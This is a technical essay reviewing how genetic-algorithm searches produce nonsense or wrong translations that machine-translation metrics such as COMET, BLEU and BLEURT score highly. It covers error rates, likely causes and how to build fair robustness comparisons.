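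Both methods treat disagreement between metrics as a sign that the target metric is wrong, so they miss mistakes that the metrics share. In 2023, Jon and Bojar assumed that the weaknesses of the target and the held-out metric were unrelated, but admitted that this was probably untrue. By 2024 they wrote that the assumption was certainly violated, since neural metrics share large parts of their architecture and training data.

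The 2023 test misses any mistake that neither metric penalizes. Negative weights make the problem worse, because they drive the search away from shared mistakes. A mistranslation that fools COMET-22, CometKiwi-22 and UniTE has a high control sum, so it loses fitness just as a good translation does, and a larger w makes the search less likely to return it.

Kovacs and colleagues tested how far one neural metric can check another. They sampled 128 translations of each source from the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro and used a single metric to choose one. They compared these choices with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step. Human raters marked errors in the translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. They rated the translations chosen by MetricX-QE, a reference-free metric, as worse than the greedy ones. Six other neural metrics, including CometKiwi-22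 and two sizes of xCOMET, scored the MetricX-QE choices higher than the greedy translations, so using any of the six as a check would have missed the drop in quality.

The choice of held-out metric can determine whether an error is detected. In one of Kovacs and colleagues' examples, a Chinese seller says that a parcel hasn't been sent yet but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and xCOMET-XXL both scored a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock higher than the greedy translation, which had no such error. COMET-22 scored it lower. With MetricX as the target, the 2023 test could have caught the mistake using COMET-22 as the held-out metric, but not using xCOMET-XXL.

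*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem in competition results. At WMT24, one system used COMET for MBR decoding. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all eleven language pairs, but human raters did not. Switching to a different neural metric didn't help. In comparisons involving this system, COMET, xCOMET and MetricX agreed with the human rankings about equally well, scoring 0.828, 0.820 and 0.822 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT scores for individual translations. Some of that correlation is desirable, since both metrics are supposed to track quality, but we can't tell from the number how much of it comes from shared errors.

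A more recent case shows several metrics failing together. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*, collected human ratings for 1,444 English translations of Chinese social media posts. One post asks how many "mǐ" something cost. The word literally means metres but is slang for money, and xCOMET gave the literal translation a high 0.880. Across the whole collection, three metrics on average preferred translations with severe errors to translations with none:

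| Rater | Error-free translations | Translations with severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Humans (0 to 3) | 2.326 | 0.287 |
| CometKiwi | 0.532 | 0.569 |
| xCOMET | 0.568 | 0.743 |
| BERTScore | 0.573 | 0.622 |

BERTScore, which compares the vectors of individual tokens, is not part of the COMET family but errs in the same way. Qiu and colleagues attribute all three metrics' failures to a preference for literal translation. If one of these metrics were the target and another the control, the search would tend to avoid these shared errors.

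A strong language model judge would be a better held-out rater than another COMET model, but it would still miss many of these errors. On the same posts, Qiu and colleagues measured agreement with the human ratings using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The three metrics scored 0.071 or less, the large open model Qwen3-235B scored 0.162, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.438.

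String-based metrics don't share a neural encoder with COMET, so their scores are more independent of COMET's. But they also penalize good paraphrases, so a fall in BLEU doesn't prove that a translation got worse. Jon and Bojar expected combining several held-out metrics to reduce the problem. This helps when at least one of them detects the error, as COMET-22 did with the seller's parcel.

### Why people have to read the results

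Researchers who select translations with a metric now often add a human check. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses CometKiwi-22 only to select translations, evaluates them with five other metrics, and adds a human evaluation for English to Japanese. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* presents its automatic ranking as provisional and states that the official ranking will come from human evaluation.

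For the 2024 test sets, Jon and Bojar read the translations themselves instead of using the held-out metric. They examined 50 results for each of seven target metrics at both w = 0 and w = 0.1, 700 in all. A result counted as adversarial if its target score was higher than before the search and the search had introduced a significant error. Significant errors were omissions, misinterpretations, additions unrelated to the source, redundant repetitions and severe word-order errors.

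The requirement of a higher target score is easier to meet than in 2023, because the published test sets use the model's first choice as the starting translation, and the best of the 40 initial candidates would usually beat it. Whether a translation counts as adversarial therefore depends mostly on the human judgment of errors. This judgment deals with most of the problems of the two-margin test. A reader can dismiss a harmless change from "he" to "she", recognise "accubation" as a mistake even if UniTE penalises it only slightly, and tell whether a translation with a lucky high score is good or bad.

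The results with w = 0 are especially useful for finding shared blind spots, because the control metrics did not influence the search. When COMET-22 was the target, the average UniTE score rose from 0.123 for the model's output to 0.311 after the search. BLEU and chrF also rose, and CometKiwi-22 barely changed. Jon and Bojar found significant new errors in 13 of the 50 translations they read, even though the translations looked better by these averages.

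## The errors that each metric rewards

The errors that the search introduces depend heavily on the metric it targets. The table shows one example for each of seven metrics. The COMET-QE-20, COMET-20 and BLEU examples come from the 2023 experiments, and the others come from the 2024 test sets.

| Target metric | Before the search | Score | After the search | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE-20 | He said he felt an adrenaline rush. | 0.6114 | Manilius nunks demised he felt adrenaline | 0.8497 |
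| CometKiwi-22 | … its save rate at 92.3%. | 0.6407 | … with touchdown rate at 92.3 Basilica | 0.7679 |
| COMET-20 | Martin Ráž went on a bike tour of Moray with his friends. | 0.8308 | Martin Ráž went on a bike tour in Christiania with his friends. | 0.9459 |
| COMET-22 | Prince William, Duke of Cambridge, … | 0.7675 | Prince Pippo, Duke of Goldwyn, … | 0.8402 |
| BLEU | And not to be ashamed for even entering into that kind of shop. | 13.1 | And promotress be ashamed to enter stagnicolous kind of shop they | 29.3 |
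| chrF | … significantly cheaper than the Department of Health | 53.4 | … mushy Asch cheaper than the Ministry oie Ministry of Health … | 81.7 |
| BLEURT | By the time I got off my seat, it was gone. | 0.3965 | Idun epicanthi got achenium tundun terebinthial off Ladakhi Morgenthaler gone.. ecliptically scholium mesonasal | 0.8183 |

Jon and Bojar picked the 2023 examples by hand for their interesting errors, so the examples show which errors can occur but not how often.

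### The COMET models

When the target is COMET-QE-20, the search fills sentences with invented names and rare words. "They have damaged it" becomes "rebels have damaged Pekin isagoge" (an isagoge is a scholarly introduction), and a bedroom dominated by a bed becomes one dominated by tourmaline, a gemstone. Some additions are ordinary words that make a claim stronger or more precise. A new law becomes a "murky" one, and "difficult" becomes "extraordinarily difficult".

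Jon and Bojar print 16 different results for this metric. In seven of them, a name or another content word replaces a pronoun at the start of the sentence, as when "We" becomes "Magdalen Galinsoga". Fifteen of the 16 starting translations end with a full stop, but only one of the results does.

The lack of a reference may explain some of these edits. Czech usually omits subject pronouns, so the source behind "He said he felt an adrenaline rush" contains no word for "he" that "Manilius" could contradict. Czech also has no articles, and the edits tend to drop them, as in "four times in last six months". An English reference would normally contain both pronouns and articles. The lack of a reference can't explain the lost full stops, because the Czech sentences have them.

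CometKiwi-22, the later reference-free model, fails to catch similar errors. In the hockey sentence from the table, "In the NHL" became "In yn" and a percent sign became "Basilica". In another result, a footballer "will toilette on rotation", and the stray word "fungo" appears after the end of the sentence.

The search produces milder errors when it optimizes for the COMET models that use a reference. In one example, a bike tour took place in Moravia, a region of the Czech Republic. The translation model had mistranslated this as "Moray", which is in Scotland, and the search changed it to Christiania, a former name of Oslo. The COMET-20 score rose by 0.115, while the UniTE score fell from 0.58 to 0.07. The search also changed "of" to "in", so the preposition may account for part of the gain. Other COMET-20 results have broken grammar, such as "We didn believe it be Absolute well received",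 which scored 0.04 higher than the correct sentence it replaced. Jon and Bojar also found doubled punctuation in some results, the opposite of what happened with COMET-QE-20.

COMET-22's results contain swapped names and the occasional foreign word, such as the Italian "stanno" in a sentence about football officials. In the example with the princes, the starting translation clumsily had William "wearing the same as" his sons' shorts. The search corrected this to "dressed the same as" but also changed William to Pippo and his son George to Alexander. The better grammar may have raised the score, with the wrong names lowering it only slightly.

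### Rewarded errors and unpunished ones

An error can therefore end up in a winning translation without having raised its score. This is clearest with BLEU, which treats all words that aren't in the reference alike. Once a candidate contains such a word, mutation can replace it with any other unmatched word without changing the score, and these changes can accumulate by chance over 300 generations. The word "stagnicolous" (living in swamps) in the table may not have raised its translation's score at all.

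The search keeps words that match the reference. One of the 2024 results doubled the BLEU score from 34.3 to 68.6. In it, a royal picture became a "fat-shunning weeny-bopper Christmas card", but a later part of the sentence matched the reference word for word.

Filler can also earn points if the candidate is too short. When a candidate of c words is shorter than its reference of r words, BLEU multiplies its score by e^(1 − r/c). Adding one unmatched word at the end raises this factor, but it also lowers the share of n-grams that match. Averaged over the four n-gram lengths, as BLEU does it, that share falls by a factor of

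((c − 3) / (c + 1))^(1/4)

When the reference has 15 words, adding a random word to a 10-word candidate raises BLEU by about 2%, because the length factor rises by about 15% and the match share falls by about 11%. For a 13-word candidate, the two effects roughly cancel. The search can therefore gain by adding nonsense to a candidate that is more than about two words shorter than the reference. One of the published results ends "for the US. Hopedale Semitize".

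Even fragments of a meaningless word can raise a chrF score. In the example from the table, the reference has "much cheaper than the Ministry of Health", and "Asch" supplies the "ch" of "much". The full output ends with "Goethe", which contains "the". The reference has this sequence twice in lower case and the rest of the candidate has it only once, so "Goethe" supplies the second match.

BLEURT is the clearest case of a metric rewarding nonsense. The reference for the example in the table is "By the time I got off the deer-stand, he was gone." The result keeps only "got", "off" and "gone" among a string of obscure words, yet its score more than doubles. In the 2024 experiments against BLEURT, raising the weight of the control metrics from zero to the largest value removed nearly all the correct words and cut average BLEU from 40.8 to 4.9, but the average BLEURT score rose from 0.822 to 0.833.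 The search without controls had therefore missed higher-scoring text that it could have reached.

For the COMET-22 examples, the published scores don't show whether the metric rewarded an error or penalised it too lightly. A wrong name may also have survived because it lowered the control scores, and Jon and Bojar don't give the weight used for each printed example. A simple check would be to undo each edit separately and score the sentence again. If changing "Pippo" back to "William" raised the COMET-22 score, the metric had penalised the error too lightly, whereas a lower score would mean that it had rewarded the error.

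### Possible causes

Jon and Bojar conjecture that COMET-QE-20 may give higher scores to longer translations, or to more specific wording even when the source is less specific.

Their own examples are evidence against a simple preference for longer translations. Of the 16 results, eight have fewer words than the starting translation, five have more and three have the same number. But the encoder splits rare words into several pieces, so its input may still be longer.

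Tests on other text also give little support to the length explanation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, compared pairs of translations that differed in length but that two professional annotators had judged equally good. For translations into English, CometKiwi preferred the shorter one 60.4% of the time. MetricX-24 gave lower scores to longer passages even when these contained no errors, a related bias that they traced to a shortage of long, error-free examples in its training data. They did not test COMET-QE-20, and a later model can have a different bias.

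*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) made one change at a time to English translations from ten languages, including Czech. One change repeated the last word of the sentence. This lowered the score from the COMET-QE model it tested more than replacing a name did, and more than even an entirely unrelated translation. A metric that simply rewarded extra words should not have penalized the repetition.

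A preference for specific wording explains the examples better than a preference for length, since the changes replace pronouns with names and add adjectives. A test could distinguish the two explanations by padding some sentences with vague phrases such as "more or less" and, in others, replacing a pronoun with a name of the same length in tokens. The padding should raise the score if the metric rewards length, and the name should raise it if the metric rewards specific wording.

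Jon and Bojar suggest a different cause for wrong names: rare words and names often have similar vectors, so the metric barely distinguishes them. Jon repeats this explanation but qualifies it with "probably". Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) measured the insensitivity directly in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. In translations from German to English, replacing a name lowered the COMET-20 score by 0.21 on average, while replacing an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.50.

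Similar vectors would explain why a wrong name lowers the score so little, but not why an edit raises it. If "Moray" and "Christiania" had the same vector, swapping them would not change the score. The explanation therefore fits the swapped names in the COMET-20 and COMET-22 results better than the higher scores that COMET-QE-20 seems to give when names replace pronouns.

Another possible cause is that the training data contains hardly any sentences like "Npaktos intimate". Foreign words may cause errors for the same reason. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) lists text in the wrong language among the inputs that might make the metric unreliable.

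Amrhein and Sennrich tested this explanation for names and numbers. They took translations from COMET-20's training data, altered a name or number in each, and lowered the human score to match. They retrained the model on about 640,000 original examples and 61,000 altered ones. The new models penalised these errors more, but even the best of them reacted much less to a changed digit than to a changed letter in an ordinary noun. Adding more altered examples did not help. The lack of such examples in the training data is therefore part of the problem, at least for names and numbers, but probably not all of it. Amrhein and Sennrich conjecture that the encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, learns nearly the same representation for different numbers, and for different rare words, before COMET's training begins, and that this is hard to undo later.

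Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, conclude instead that the underlying networks can represent the difference between names, and that metrics fail because their training doesn't teach them to use it. Their evidence comes from replacing names in the reference rather than the candidate. In 27% of cases, xCOMET-XXL gave a translation a higher score against the altered reference than against the correct one. When they showed the altered references to a translation model, Qwen3.5-27B, its output hardly changed.

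Two things weaken this argument. Qwen3.5 is not the encoder inside xCOMET, so its success doesn't show that xCOMET's encoder distinguishes between names. The altered references, which a language model wrote, also probably differ from the originals in more than the name. They raised chrF by 43 points on average, and replacing a name shouldn't make a reference share far more characters with a translation.

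A more direct test would be to freeze COMET's encoder and train a small classifier on its sentence vectors to detect whether two sentences name the same person. If the classifier succeeded, the vectors would contain the information, and the problem would be the metric's training. If the classifier failed, the encoder or the averaging over tokens would have lost the names before the output layer could compare them.

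### How the wordlist shapes the results

All of these explanations start from results that contain many rare words, partly because of the wordlist. Most entries in a large wordlist are rare, so a random draw usually gives a rare word. The search would put rare words into translations even if the metric did not score them higher than common ones.

In the 2023 experiments, Jon and Bojar also ran the search against COMET-QE-20 without the wordlist, using only words from the initial candidates and the dictionary. The results averaged 0.555 on COMET-QE-20, practically the same as the 0.551 reached with the wordlist, so the search can push the score just as high without obscure vocabulary. The average UniTE score still fell with the smaller pool, to 0.032, but not as far as the −0.326 reached with the wordlist. The metric's weakness exists with or without the wordlist, but the wordlist makes the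 translations look much stranger. Each figure comes from a single run.

If the word list hadn't accidentally included foreign words, the search might not have revealed that BLEURT rewards them. Other weaknesses may likewise involve text that isn't in the list. For example, a search that inserts English words could not have produced the string of mixed scripts and symbols that Deguchi and colleagues used to fool COMET-22.

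The search can also miss a weakness even when the words that would expose it are available. COMET-20 scores barely change when a digit is changed, yet none of the printed results replaces one number with another. If the starting translation already has the correct number, changing it doesn't raise the score. A search for higher scores tends to find errors that raise the score themselves or accompany a real improvement. It is less suited to finding errors that barely affect the score, which may matter more in practice because ordinary translation systems make them.

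### Does it matter if no system writes such text?

One objection is that how a metric scores gibberish may not matter if developers use it only to compare competent systems, since no working translation system would write "Npaktos intimate". Jon and Bojar point out that COMET-20 and COMET-QE-20 agree with human ratings about equally well on well-formed translations, although the search damages COMET-QE-20's results far more.

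The main reply, from Huang and Baldwin (2023) in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, is that metrics that guide training or selection will inevitably have to score text unlike anything existing systems produce. Amrhein and Sennrich add that even if no one trains on a metric, a research community that keeps whichever model scores higher may gradually drift towards the metric's blind spots.

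The strength of this reply depends on how much freedom the system has. Choosing among a competent model's candidates won't produce "Manilius nunks", but it can easily favour a wrong name, since the model wrote "Moray" without the search. Training on a metric changes the model, so it can lead much further from normal text, and systems trained this way have sometimes collapsed into a single meaningless output. Developers can limit this by keeping the model close to its original behaviour, but a fluent sentence with the wrong name would satisfy that restriction.

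The weakness with names also shows up in realistic text. Karpinska and colleagues tested fluent sentences that differed from a good translation in only one respect, such as naming John Oliver instead of Stephen Colbert. COMET-QE penalized such a replacement less than a misspelled word.

Nonsense and unrelated text matter most when a metric's score is used to judge whether a translation is good enough to use and no human reads it. In a separate experiment, Jon and Bojar found that COMET-QE-20 scored a message unrelated to the source above the real translation in 13 of 150 cases. A program that relied on the score would have selected these messages over the real translations, although a reader who knew both languages would have rejected all 13.

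## Comparing metrics by how easily they are fooled

The printed examples show which errors each metric can miss, but ranking the metrics requires counts. Jon and Bojar published two sets of counts, one in 2023 that used UniTE to judge the translations and one in 2024 based on their own reading of them.

### The 2023 count

For the 2023 comparison, Jon and Bojar applied their two-margin test to 150 Czech-to-English news sentences from 2018, drawing new words from the full English wordlist.

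| Target metric | Target score rose | Target score rose and UniTE fell | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-20 | 128 (85%) | 57 (38%) | 31–46% |
| BLEU | 150 (100%) | 113 (75%) | 68–82% |
| COMET-QE-20 | 148 (99%) | 142 (95%) | 90–97% |

The last column is not in the paper. It follows from the counts by Wilson's formula, which gives the range of underlying rates compatible with a count if the sentences are a random sample. For a share p of n sentences, the limits are

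[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because neighbouring sentences in a news test set are not independent. Several of the printed examples come from one article about Missouri, and a name that fools a metric in one sentence may fool it again in the next.

The three intervals are far enough apart that the order is reliable for this procedure. However, luck alone could produce about as many cases as COMET-20 had, so 38% is not the share of sentences on which COMET-20 has a real weakness. Jon and Bojar give no count for chrF, but it would probably have done worse than BLEU, because the average UniTE score fell further when they optimised chrF (from 0.382 to −0.510) than when they optimised BLEU (from 0.324 to −0.249).

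### The 2024 count

For GAATME, Jon and Bojar used Czech-to-English sentences from the WMT22 test set. They read 50 results for each of the seven targets at each of two control weights w. The table gives the share of each 50 that scored higher than the translation model's first choice and also contained a serious new error. The intervals again come from Wilson's formula.

| Target metric | w = 0 | 95% interval | w = 0.1 | 95% interval |
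|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 78% | 65–87% | 96% | 87–99% |
| BLEU | 70% | 56–81% | 98% | 90–100% |
| BLEURT | 78% | 65–87% | 76% | 63–86% |
| COMET-20 | 22% | 13–35% | 78% | 65–87% |
| COMET-22 | 26% | 16–40% | 38% | 26–52% |
| UniTE | 22% | 13–35% | 44% | 31–58% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 20% | 11–33% | 30% | 19–44% |

Without controls, chrF, BLEU and BLEURT are clearly easier to fool than COMET-20, COMET-22, UniTE and CometKiwi-22. The smallest gap between the two groups is between BLEU, with 35 cases, and COMET-22, with 13, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The order within the second group is not meaningful, since those four metrics differ by at most three sentences.

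At w = 0.1, COMET-20 also fails most of the time. The smallest gap is now between BLEURT, with 38 cases, and UniTE, with 22. Chance would produce a gap this large in about one in 500 comparisons of equally robust metrics, so the difference is still convincing even though seven metrics allow 21 comparisons.

Jon and Bojar used the same source sentences throughout, so a paired test, which uses only the sentences on which two metrics differ, could be more sensitive. At w = 0, CometKiwi-22 had 10 cases and COMET-22 had 13. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if all 10 were among the 13, leaving three sentences that count against COMET-22 alone. Three sentences would all point the same way by chance one time in four, so no pairing of these results could establish a difference. At w = 0.1, CometKiwi-22 had 15 cases and UniTE had 22. With the same kind of overlap, seven sentences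 would all point the same way, which happens by chance one time in 64. The sentence-level labels could settle that comparison because, unlike the published totals, they show which sentences the two metrics have in common.

The intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of sentences. They leave out the judgment of what counts as a serious error, the randomness of the search, and the choice of language pair and translation model. Jon and Bojar do not report how often two readers agreed on which errors were serious.

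### What the largest control weight measures

Jon and Bojar conclude that COMET-22 and UniTE are particularly robust. COMET-22's result at w = 0.1 is weak evidence of its robustness, because the control metrics had too much influence.

At this weight, all 50 results contained a serious new error when the target was COMET-22, CometKiwi-22, BLEURT, BLEU or chrF, so the rate in the table for these metrics is the share of results that scored higher than before. When the target was UniTE, all 50 results scored higher and 22 contained a new error, so its rate is the share with a new error. COMET-22's 38% and UniTE's 44% are therefore not directly comparable.

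The published averages explain the difference. When the search targeted COMET-22, lowering the control scores added 0.26 to fitness, three times the 0.085 that the search without controls had gained on the target. When the target was UniTE, the search without controls gained 0.505, and even lowering all four control metrics to their lowest averages in any run would have added only about 0.16.

The weights in between are more informative, but Jon and Bojar did not annotate those results. At w = 0.03, the average COMET-22 score rose from 0.794 for the original translations to 0.854, while average BLEU fell from 39.9 to 22.6 and average UniTE from 0.123 to −0.532. At w = 0.02, the average CometKiwi-22 score rose from 0.751 to 0.810, while BLEU fell to 17.8 and UniTE to −0.526. Most of these translations probably scored higher than the originals despite being worse. If so, the share that fooled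 each metric was well above the 38% and 30% in the table.

At w = 0, the rate shows how often errors appear when an optimiser maximises only the metric, which resembles developers selecting or training on a score. At the nonzero weight, with suitable controls, it shows how often the search can find a bad translation with a high score. A metric can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, as COMET-20 did with rates of 22% and 78%.

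### Why CometKiwi-22 looks both fragile and robust

Jon and Bojar describe CometKiwi-22, along with BLEU, as very susceptible to overfitting, because scores on most other metrics fall when the search optimises for CometKiwi-22. However, CometKiwi-22 has the lowest rate of new errors in their annotation. The next table shows how the average scores changed from those of the original translations at w = 0.

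| Target metric | BLEU | COMET-22 | CometKiwi-22 | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | +18.3 | −0.160 | −0.243 | −0.556 |
| BLEU | +23.5 | −0.064 | −0.144 | −0.280 |
| BLEURT | +0.9 | −0.073 | −0.140 | −0.364 |
| COMET-20 | +9.7 | +0.057 | −0.012 | +0.278 |
| COMET-22 | +8.5 | +0.085 | −0.009 | +0.188 |
| UniTE | +5.5 | +0.023 | −0.025 | +0.505 |
| CometKiwi-22 | −4.6 | +0.015 | +0.073 | −0.043 |

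Optimising any of the six metrics that use the reference raised BLEU, while optimising CometKiwi-22, which does not use it, lowered BLEU. This is probably because metrics that compare the candidate with the reference tend to reward wording closer to the reference, which is what BLEU measures. Optimising CometKiwi-22 does not push the search towards the reference's wording, so the search can replace one correct phrase with another, which lowers BLEU even though the translation is still acceptable.

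Averages also reflect the net effect of repairs and new errors, whereas the annotation counts only new errors. For example, one search might repair an old mistake in 20 of 50 sentences and introduce a new one in 13, while another repairs an old mistake in 2 and introduces a new one in 10. The first may well raise a held-out metric's average and the second may lower it, even though the second introduced fewer errors. The human reference gives COMET-22 information about old mistakes that CometKiwi-22 has to infer from the Czech.

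When the search optimised CometKiwi-22, UniTE fell by only 0.043 and COMET-22 rose slightly. UniTE fell by 0.280 when the search optimised BLEU, so grouping CometKiwi-22 with BLEU is misleading. With 10 cases in 50, CometKiwi-22 may not really have the lowest error rate. The two findings are compatible, and neither shows that CometKiwi-22 is more or less robust than COMET-22.

### Why the 2023 gap does not carry over to the 2022 models

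In 2023, the reference-free COMET model failed on 95% of the sentences and the reference-based one on 38%. This gap did not recur in 2024, when the reference-free CometKiwi-22 failed on 20% and the reference-based COMET-22 on 26%, a difference within the noise. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that reference-free metrics are easier to fool in general.

Almost everything changed between the two experiments:

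| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-free model | COMET-QE-20 | CometKiwi-22 |
| Reference-based model | COMET-20 | COMET-20, COMET-22 |
| Judge | UniTE, any drop above 0.001 | human readers, serious new errors only |
| Starting translation | best initial candidate by the target metric | translation model's first choice |
| New words | English wordlist | English wordlist and words of the reference |
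| Generations | 300 | 150 |
| Test sentences | 2018 news | WMT22 |

COMET-20 is the only learned metric targeted in both experiments. Its rate without controls was 38% in 2023 and 22% in 2024, so the change in procedure may make a large difference. COMET-QE-20 was not a target in 2024, so its 95% rate cannot be compared directly with the later figures.

The reference words favour metrics that use the reference. When a reference word such as "ministry" is the right translation, inserting it improves the sentence and raises its score under any sensible reference-based metric. The search can therefore succeed by improving the translation, and the result doesn't count as adversarial unless the search also introduces a serious error. CometKiwi-22 can reward the same word if it suits the Czech source, but not for matching the reference, which it doesn't use.

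A search that raises its score by copying from the reference can also copy the reference's errors, so the higher score reflects a better translation only to the extent that the reference is correct. Kim and colleagues examined nine language pairs in the WMT campaigns from 2022 to 2024 and found that between 19% and 87% of the human references contained at least one marked error.

Jon and colleagues provided better evidence on the two generations of COMET while preparing for the WMT23 competition, when they ran the same search with the older and the newer models. They used MBR decoding instead of the human reference. On the 150 sentences from 2018, optimising COMET-20 alone gave an average BLEU of 29.7, and adding COMET-QE-20 with equal weight lowered it to 25.1. Optimising COMET-22 alone gave 29.8, and adding CometKiwi-22 raised it to 31.7. BLEURT, which was not used in the search, showed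 the same pattern, falling from 0.712 to 0.705 with the older reference-free model and rising from 0.714 to 0.731 with the newer one. UniTE rose in both cases.

On 150 sentences from 2022, adding the older reference-free model, COMET-QE-20, lowered BLEU by 5.7 points, while adding the newer one, CometKiwi-22, changed almost nothing. CometKiwi-22 therefore seems to do much less damage as a search objective. Part of the difference may be that the search changes fewer sentences with the newer models, and so has fewer chances to make them worse. With both older models in the fitness function, 86% of the 2018 results were new sentences, compared with 57% for the newer pair.

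### Testing another metric on an evolved set

Each entry in the published GAATME sets contains a Czech source, the original machine translation, the evolved translation and the target metric's score for each. Anyone can use these pairs to test a metric that had no part in the search. The tester scores both translations with the new metric and counts how often it scores the original higher:

A(m, S) = (number of pairs in S where m scores the original above the evolved translation) / (number of pairs in S)

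Here m is the metric under test and S is the set of pairs. A perfect metric would reach 1 if the original were the better translation in every pair, but in many pairs it is not. At w = 0, with the learned COMET metrics or UniTE as the target, human readers found serious new errors in only 20% to 26% of the results. Some of the remaining evolved translations are as good as the originals or better, so a metric that scores them higher is right. The tester has to remove these pairs first, using human labels.

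Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) had already used tests of this form in *ACES*, on errors chosen in advance. Each of its 36,476 examples has a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. The good translation may contain flaws, as long as it is better than the incorrect one.

Researchers often report the results of such tests as a version of Kendall's tau, which equals 2A − 1 if there are no ties. A string-based metric can give both translations the same score, so tau needs a rule for ties. The rule has changed over the years, and *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023) mentions versions that penalise a metric's ties, treat them as a separate group or adjust for them. In a test where one translation contains a serious error, a tie should count as a failure because the metric has missed the error.

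### Why a set is biased against its own target

The target metric can't get a fair score on a set evolved against it. A pair counts as adversarial only if the target scored the evolved translation higher, so the target's A on the labelled pairs is 0 by construction, and any other metric, however bad, will do at least as well.

If two metrics each prefer the worse translation in 20% of all the pairs that a search might produce, they are equally accurate. But if their mistakes are unrelated and a tester keeps only the pairs that fool the first metric, the first picks the better translation in 0% of them and the second in 80%, entirely because of the selection. If the second metric instead shares half of the first one's mistakes, it picks the better translation in 50%. A metric similar to the one used for selection therefore looks worse than an unrelated metric of the same quality.

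In the pair about Prince William, from the set evolved against COMET-22, the original translation shares 13 words with the reference, while the evolved version, with Prince Pippo, Duke of Goldwyn, shares nine. Even a program that only counts shared words would therefore rank this pair correctly, though COMET-22 does not. COMET-22 does better than BLEU on the set evolved against BLEU. At w = 0.1, the average COMET-22 score on that set fell from 0.794 to 0.363, so COMET-22 would rank most of those pairs correctly.

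The control metrics also get an unfair advantage. When w is above zero, a control tends to order the pairs correctly whatever its general quality. BLEURT, COMET-20 and any later metric don't have this advantage, so a comparison between UniTE and a new metric on the sets evolved against COMET-22 would favour UniTE.

The same bias occurs in other fields. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied language-understanding tests from which an algorithm had removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model, the adversary. They tried 18 adversaries on four datasets. A model tested on questions filtered with its own pretrained network nearly always fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. On one dataset, most models answered 80% to 90% of the full set correctly. After filtering with the strongest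 adversary, none exceeded 45%, and the scores were so close that a few answers could change the order.

The filtering also tended to keep questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Evolved translations could have a similar problem, because a search for disagreement between metrics may find sentences whose quality is debatable as well as obvious errors. Phang and colleagues still consider filtered datasets useful for making tests harder, but they recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the adversary's own score.

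### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison of seven metrics needs seven searches with equal effort. Effort is best measured by the number of candidates scored, because equal computing time would allow far fewer attempts against a slow metric such as BLEURT. Every search should start from the same translations and use the same pool of words. GAATME mostly meets these conditions, but it doesn't equalise the influence of the control metrics, because the same weight w has such different effects. Instead of using a weight, the search could look for the worst translation that still scores higher than the starting one on the target metric.

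Searching for equally long against each metric does not guarantee equal progress. When UniTE was the target, its average score was 0.628 without controls and 0.643 with w = 0.01. A penalty can't raise the highest attainable target score, so the search without controls had evidently missed better-scoring translations. Saving the best candidate after 50, 100 and 150 generations, and labelling all three, would show whether the error rate was still rising when the search stopped.

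Each metric also needs its own evolved set, and every metric should be tested on every set except its own. In a table with one row per set and one column per metric, the columns would show which metrics catch errors that fool the others, and the rows would show which errors are hardest to catch. All the metrics under test would need the same controls, or none. One option is to use a separate group of metrics as controls and leave that group out of the ranking.

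At least two people should label the pairs, without knowing which translation came from the search. The sample also has to be larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 20% and 30%, a study needs about 290 sentences per metric, if it treats the samples as independent. Detecting a difference between 20% and 26% takes about 770. A search as slow as the slowest from 2023, but cut to 150 generations, would take one graphics card about five days per metric for 290 sentences. Labelling would probably cost more, because seven metrics would produce about 2,000 pairs.

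A set of errors chosen in advance avoids the bias towards any target, but it tests only the errors someone thought of. The ACES examples are suitable because Amrhein and colleagues did not drop any based on how metrics performed. *ACES* (2023), a later round of the same test, includes five of the GAATME metrics. The table's overall score is a weighted sum over ten kinds of error, with a maximum of 29.1. The middle columns show tau values for two of these, and the last column repeats the GAATME rate at w = 0.

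| Metric | Overall ACES score | Mistranslation | Wrong language | Fooled by the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −2.9 | −0.227 | 0.660 | 70% |
| chrF | 3.7 | 0.162 | 0.693 | 78% |
| BLEURT | 12.0 | 0.427 | 0.536 | 78% |
| COMET-22 | 13.5 | 0.402 | 0.078 | 26% |
| CometKiwi | 18.0 | 0.614 | −0.307 | 20% |

In both tests, the string-based metrics rank near the bottom and CometKiwi ranks at the top. The results differ for BLEURT, which is close to COMET-22 on ACES but three times as easy to fool by search. On ACES, BLEURT usually gives a lower score to a translation in the wrong language, yet the search showed that it rewards strings of foreign and obscure words. The ACES result gave little reason to suspect that weakness.

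Despite its high overall score, CometKiwi also does poorly at detecting translations into the wrong language. Its score of −0.307 in this category means that it picked the translation in the right language only about 35% of the time. A correct translation into the wrong language keeps the meaning of the source, and a metric built on a multilingual encoder may reward that. This category has one fifth of the weight of mistranslation in the overall score, so the failure hardly affects the ranking.

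### Later uses and newer metrics

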